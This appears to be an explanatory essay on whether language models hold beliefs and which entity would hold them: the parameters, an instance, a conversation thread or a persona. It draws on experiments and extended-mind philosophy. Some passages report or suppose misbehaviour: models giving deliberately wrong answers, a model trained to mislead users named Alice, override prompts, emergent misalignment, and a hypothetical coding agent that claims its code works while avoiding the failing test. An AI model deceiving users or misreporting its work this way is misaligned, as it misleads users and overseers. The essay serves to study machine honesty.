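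A different instruction, which simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, was much harder to dislodge. Gemini then usually went on identifying itself as Qwen unless the researchers gave it convincing evidence to the contrary or used prompts designed to override its instructions. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues infer that the plain instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself, so that it was honestly mistaken when it said "I am Qwen". This is plausible, because a model has little other evidence about which model it is. But the experiment is not conclusive, since a model might follow a plain instruction more firmly than an instruction to pretend without believing either.

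Some false answers can be explained even more simply, without assuming that the model intends to deceive. A user told Gemma 3 27B, another Google model, that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help to build a weapon, and that it must reply with a single letter. It often gave a wrong letter and then openly explained that it had done so on purpose, so it was not trying to deceive the user. Other researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice. Such a model is probably not trying to mislead Alice either.

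Smith and colleagues give two further reasons why a model's beliefs are harder to work out than an animal's. First, we can often infer what an agent believes from what it does if we know what it wants. A dog's wants are fairly obvious, but it is unclear what a language model wants, if anything. Second, a model in a conversation only talks, so if it contradicts itself, we can't look to its other behaviour to tell which statement it believes.

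Smolin and Wilder avoid the first of these problems by supplying the goal. Their prompts specify the penalty for a missed case or the payout of a bet, so the model's choices can reveal its degree of belief. They also give the model the same information about a patient every time. Their results therefore show that capable models are consistent across questions about one situation, which is compatible with Smith and colleagues' finding that a new context can change the answers. A model can reasonably change its answer when the new context contains new evidence, but it would be evidence against stable belief if its answers changed just as much when someone only asked for a performance. Gemini's different reactions to "You are Qwen" and the White House scene suggest that at least one model treats new evidence and requests for a performance differently.

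Combining the two approaches would give a better test for lies. Researchers could infer a model's degree of belief from a range of choices, then check whether its statements under pressure depart from the belief that still predicts those choices. Smith and colleagues think agents may be the best subjects, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. For example, a coding agent might report that a program works but avoid running the one test that would fail. A habit from training could produce the same behaviour, so the researchers would also need to fix the fault, let the agent learn that it was fixed, and see whether it still avoided the test.

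## Which thing would hold the belief

If a coding agent avoids a test that would fail, and someone says "it knew about the fault", "it" could mean the file of parameters, the running program, the particular conversation or the character called Claude or ChatGPT, since all of them had some part in what happened. Shanahan separates the bare model from the system around it, and Bennett and Hacker warn against crediting a brain with knowledge that only a person can have. Both points suggest that we could be right that something here has a belief but misidentify what has it. Philosophers had a related argument in the 1990s about whether the information in a man's notebook could count as one of his beliefs.

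### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the museum, reads that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

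Clark and Chalmers think that saying Otto only believed the address was in his notebook makes the explanation needlessly complicated. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory, and Otto relies on his notebook just as constantly. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks there. If the two men had different beliefs about the museum before they looked it up, the difference was outside their heads.

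Most of what people can look up does not count as something they believe. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary, since people might also acquire beliefs subliminally. A tourist who consults a guidebook once does not meet the first condition. They think the internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except perhaps for someone who was unusually reliant on computers and trusted what they found.

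The believer is still Otto, not the notebook, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself is best seen as a system made up of a human body and a notebook. The notebook entry helps make up his belief, much as certain connections in Inga's brain help make up hers.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject this in "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter of *The Extended Mind*, edited by Menary (2010). They begin with a joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. Their point is that connecting an object to a thinker, however closely, does not make the object part of the thinking. They also hold that thought requires states whose meaning is not derived, and the ink in Otto's notebook has meaning only because people use it that way.

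Clark replied that the joke works just as well with a brain cell. No single cell thinks that two and two make four, but brain cells are parts of something that does. He also pointed out that people sometimes solve problems by picturing overlapping circles, which stand for groups of things only by convention, and that this is surely thinking. These replies show that a notebook could be part of a believer, but not that Otto's is. Brie Gertler, another critic, separates the claim that a calculator could be part of someone's thinking from the more contentious claim that particular beliefs could lie outside the brain. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the most consistent way to resist the second claim may be to say that people believe only what they are currently thinking. On that view, Inga also had no belief about the museum until she thought of it.

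If Clark and Chalmers are right, stored text can be part of a believer without believing anything itself. Even readers unconvinced by the Otto example accept that brain cells are part of a believer but believe nothing themselves. So even if a model's parameters were exactly like an encyclopedia, that would not show that an assistant built around them believes nothing.

### Is an assistant like Otto?

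An assistant relies on its parameters constantly, since it uses them to produce every token, but it is less clear whether it can easily retrieve what they store. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. They think Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, but they would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle to retrieve the address and often failed. GPT-3 was in roughly that position when it could retrieve an invented fact in one direction but not the other.

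The condition about automatic acceptance does not really fit the parameters, because an assistant without them is only software for passing text back and forth, with nothing in it that could accept or reject an entry. Otto, by contrast, still wants to see an exhibition when he doesn't have his notebook. The parameters both store the address and do the reading, so they are more like Otto's brain and notebook combined.

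This limits how far Otto's case applies to assistants. The case shows how something that already has beliefs could keep some of them on paper, but not how something without beliefs could come to have them. If nothing in an assistant can accept a claim or act on it, a better notebook won't give it beliefs.

A database that an assistant searches is more like Otto's notebook. If a hotel's assistant has to check the booking system before answering any question about rooms, and always follows what it finds, the booking system meets the first three conditions. The web usually does not, because a good assistant compares pages and ignores the dubious ones. The more carefully an assistant examines a source, the less the source resembles the notebook, because people treat evidence this way but not normally their own memories.

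Notes that an assistant saves for its own later use are closer still, because the assistant also put them there. Suppose two copies of an assistant have identical parameters. One has saved a note that its user, Priya, is allergic to peanuts. The other has saved a note that she is allergic to shellfish, because she mistyped. The copies will plan different dinners. If they have beliefs about Priya's allergy at all, their beliefs differ, and as with Twin Otto, the difference is in the notes rather than in the part that looks most like a brain, which here is the parameters.

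### From the file to the conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers returns to the question of where to draw the boundaries and describes the things we talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". Roughly, something has a quasi-belief if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as having the belief, whether or not the belief is genuine. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs. That is true, but it is reasonable to ask first which thing has the quasi-beliefs. As Beckmann and Butlin point out in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), even someone who regards all such talk as a useful fiction has to say which outputs belong to the same fictional mind.

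Chalmers considers several candidates, and Beckmann and Butlin set out his reasons for and against them. The model is a mathematical function. It doesn't change during a conversation, need not be running anywhere, and behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a data centre in New York may produce the first reply in a conversation, one in Texas the second and one in California the third, while a single chip may be working on many people's conversations at once.

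The remaining candidate is what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. A virtual instance can be real without being inside any one machine, though it may seem too insubstantial to believe anything. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an online essay, retells his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world and which nobody considers imaginary for that reason.

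Some services switch models mid-conversation, for example from a fast one to one that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. On this view, Priya would be talking to the same thing throughout, even if the model changed after her third question.

Beckmann and Butlin disagree because of how attention works. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers that it can draw on when it processes later ones. When Llama 3 70B processes the token in position 101, it can draw on the 100 earlier positions through 8 sets of stored numbers in each of 80 layers, which makes 64,000 separate connections. These connections can carry something like a plan. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude to continue a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's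 next line ended in "rabbit", and the researchers found a representation of that word active before the line began.

If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the stored numbers, which only the first model can use. It would compute its own numbers from the transcript and might end the line with "habit". If the same model resumed on a different server, it would recompute almost exactly the same numbers and still be on track to end the line with "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model brings a new mind, but changing the server need not.

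The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a conversation contains any lasting mind. He thinks little more than the transcript connects one step to the next, and he calls the apparent conversation partner an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored numbers provide a much richer connection. Birch could answer that anyone with the parameters can recompute those numbers from the transcript. But recomputing them requires the *same* parameters, just as a diary may remind its writer of a whole afternoon but give anyone else only a few facts.

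Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin, this means looking for the things whose behaviour we can predict well from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system up more finely than necessary. Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that models do not pass this test, but they think instances do. On their account, an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals its instructions give it.

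The choice of candidate affects whether ordinary statements are true. Suppose that anything that can reliably use a fact knows it. Priya has just told her assistant that her sister's train arrives at 6.40. Priya's allergy is recorded in a saved note that the assistant opens whenever it plans a meal, but it has not opened the note today.

| Does it know… | The model | Priya's conversation | Another user's conversation | Priya's assistant, with its tools and notes |
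|---|---|---|---|---|
| that Paris is the capital of France? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| when the train arrives? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| what Priya is allergic to? | No | Not yet | No | Yes |

An engineer who says "the model doesn't know when the train arrives" and a user who says "it knows, I just told it" can both be right. The engineer means the parameters, which a conversation doesn't change, while the user means the assistant that will remind Priya to leave for the station.

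### The character in the conversation

People who say that ChatGPT or Claude believes something may also mean the character they seem to be talking to. Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part, usually that of a helpful assistant. Shanahan later wrote that this way of speaking lets us describe chatbots in human terms with some impunity. Saying that the character believes Burundi is south of Rwanda need not be a claim about the machinery, just as "Hamlet believes that his uncle is a murderer" is not a claim about the actor.

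One of their examples is a game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if we regenerate that reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. An honest person would have had one object in mind all along, while the chatbot had apparently not chosen anything. This is good evidence against a particular hidden belief, but it doesn't generalise to everything a chatbot says. Claude's "rabbit" shows that a model can sometimes settle on something before writing it.

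On a strong version of the role-play view, there is no believer, because the model only produces characters, which are too fleeting to believe anything. Beckmann and Butlin think recent experiments give some of the characters more substance. Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as analyst, librarian and ghost, and averaged the models' internal numbers for each role. In one model, Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. In all three models, the most important direction separated roles close to the ordinary assistant from roles such as ghosts and demons.

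Beckmann and Butlin then ran their own small experiment. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to describe itself as conscious, and edited the numbers stored for the model's earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant end of this direction. They left the words of the conversation unchanged. When asked "Who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a "language model" all ten times after it. The character therefore depended partly on internal traces of the model's earlier replies, which is more continuity than we would expect on a strong version of the role-play view.

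For a question about belief, it matters whether a change of character also changes what the model treats as true, and Beckmann and Butlin report two relevant studies. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction that distinguished true claims from false ones could change with the character. Sturgeon and colleagues found that such distinctions mostly stayed the same when models played historical figures, such as Charles Darwin. The changes were wider in models with "emergent misalignment", in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects too.

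So an assistant that plays a flat-earther at a user's request may well be like an actor, and keep its ordinary view that the Earth is round. Some deeper changes of character may affect what the model takes to be true. Beckmann and Butlin call the deeper, more stable characters personas and the superficial ones roles. However, these studies rely on truth probes, so a character whose "truths" differ from the assistant's might just be reasoning from different premises.

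If personas matter this much, we could divide up the believers differently. Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways to do this, but they don't choose among these and the virtual instance.

On the *instance-persona view*, a conversation that drifts from the assistant to a very different persona contains first one mind and then another. Compare Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through the front of his brain. People who knew him said that he was "no longer Gage", but he is usually considered one man who changed, partly because he kept his memories. Similarly, if Priya mentions the train and the assistant later turns into a self-declared ghost, the ghost can still tell her when to leave for the station. The belief about the train seems to have survived the change, even though the view implies that the mind holding it was replaced. Beckmann and Butlin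 accept that this is a disadvantage of the view.

The *model-persona view* instead counts the assistant in everyone's conversations as one mind. This fits the experience of a user who loses an account, coaxes the same model back into a favourite persona and feels they have found an old friend. But suppose one user credibly tells the assistant that the left won an election held after its training, while another credibly tells it that the right won. On this view, a single mind then believes both claims. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. Such a mind would have many branches, each with its own experiences.

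The comparison is limited because, when a person changes their mind, the later belief replaces the earlier one, and the person can often say why. The two conversations about the election have no contact with each other, so neither belief replaces the other. To predict what the assistant will say about the election, we have to know which conversation it is in, and once we know that, ascribing both beliefs to a larger mind adds nothing to the prediction. For an interpretationist, at least, that is a reason to ascribe beliefs like these to the instance.

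### Copies that share a train of thought

Smolin and Wilder tested how far the degree of belief they had inferred from a model's answers belonged to the model rather than to one run of it. They gave a model a case from one of their three settings, such as a game of Werewolf, and asked it to reason about how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf. They did this five times and got five different stretches of reasoning, because a model's output is partly random. They then made several copies of each stretch and asked the model for a probability separately on each copy.

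All the copies had the same parameters and the same evidence. If the belief belonged only to the model, it should make no difference which stretch of reasoning a copy had inherited. Smolin and Wilder therefore calculated how much of the variation in the answers about a case was due to differences between the stretches:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between stretches}}{\text{variance between stretches} + \text{variance within a stretch}}$$

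Suppose the average answers for the five stretches of reasoning are typically about 10 percentage points from the overall average, and each copy's answer is about 10 points from the average for its own stretch. The two variances are then equal, so the result is 0.5. If copies with the same reasoning always gave the same answer, and different stretches led to different answers, the result would be 1.

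The results for Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 were typically around 0.5, so shared reasoning accounted for about half of the variation. Smolin and Wilder also gave all 16 of their original prompts to copies of each stretch. Answers from one stretch usually predicted other answers from the same stretch better than they predicted answers from a different one, sometimes by a wide margin, but predictions from a different stretch were still usually better than guesswork. Smolin and Wilder conclude that instances of a model tend to have similar beliefs, but that it is sometimes useful to distinguish one instance's beliefs from another's.

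This supports Goldstein and Lederman's choice of the instance over the model, but it does not settle how many believers there are. Five clerks who read the same memo about a suspicious player will also give similar answers, but they are still five people. The copies might also be separate believers that inherited the same reasoning. Even copies that shared every word of that reasoning disagreed a good deal in the test. Some of this disagreement comes from randomness in how the model chooses its tokens, and a doctor asked twice to put a percentage on the same patient might also give different figures. But the disagreement suggests that an instance's degree of belief, if it has one, is a rough range rather than a precise number.

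Smolin and Wilder also chose cases where the evidence left room for doubt. Copies of a capable model would rarely disagree about the capital of France, however they reasoned about it first. We can therefore say that the model knows the answer, much as we say that the barn owl hunts at night because individual barn owls do. But copies playing Werewolf could differ in whom they suspect, so we have to say which copy we mean.
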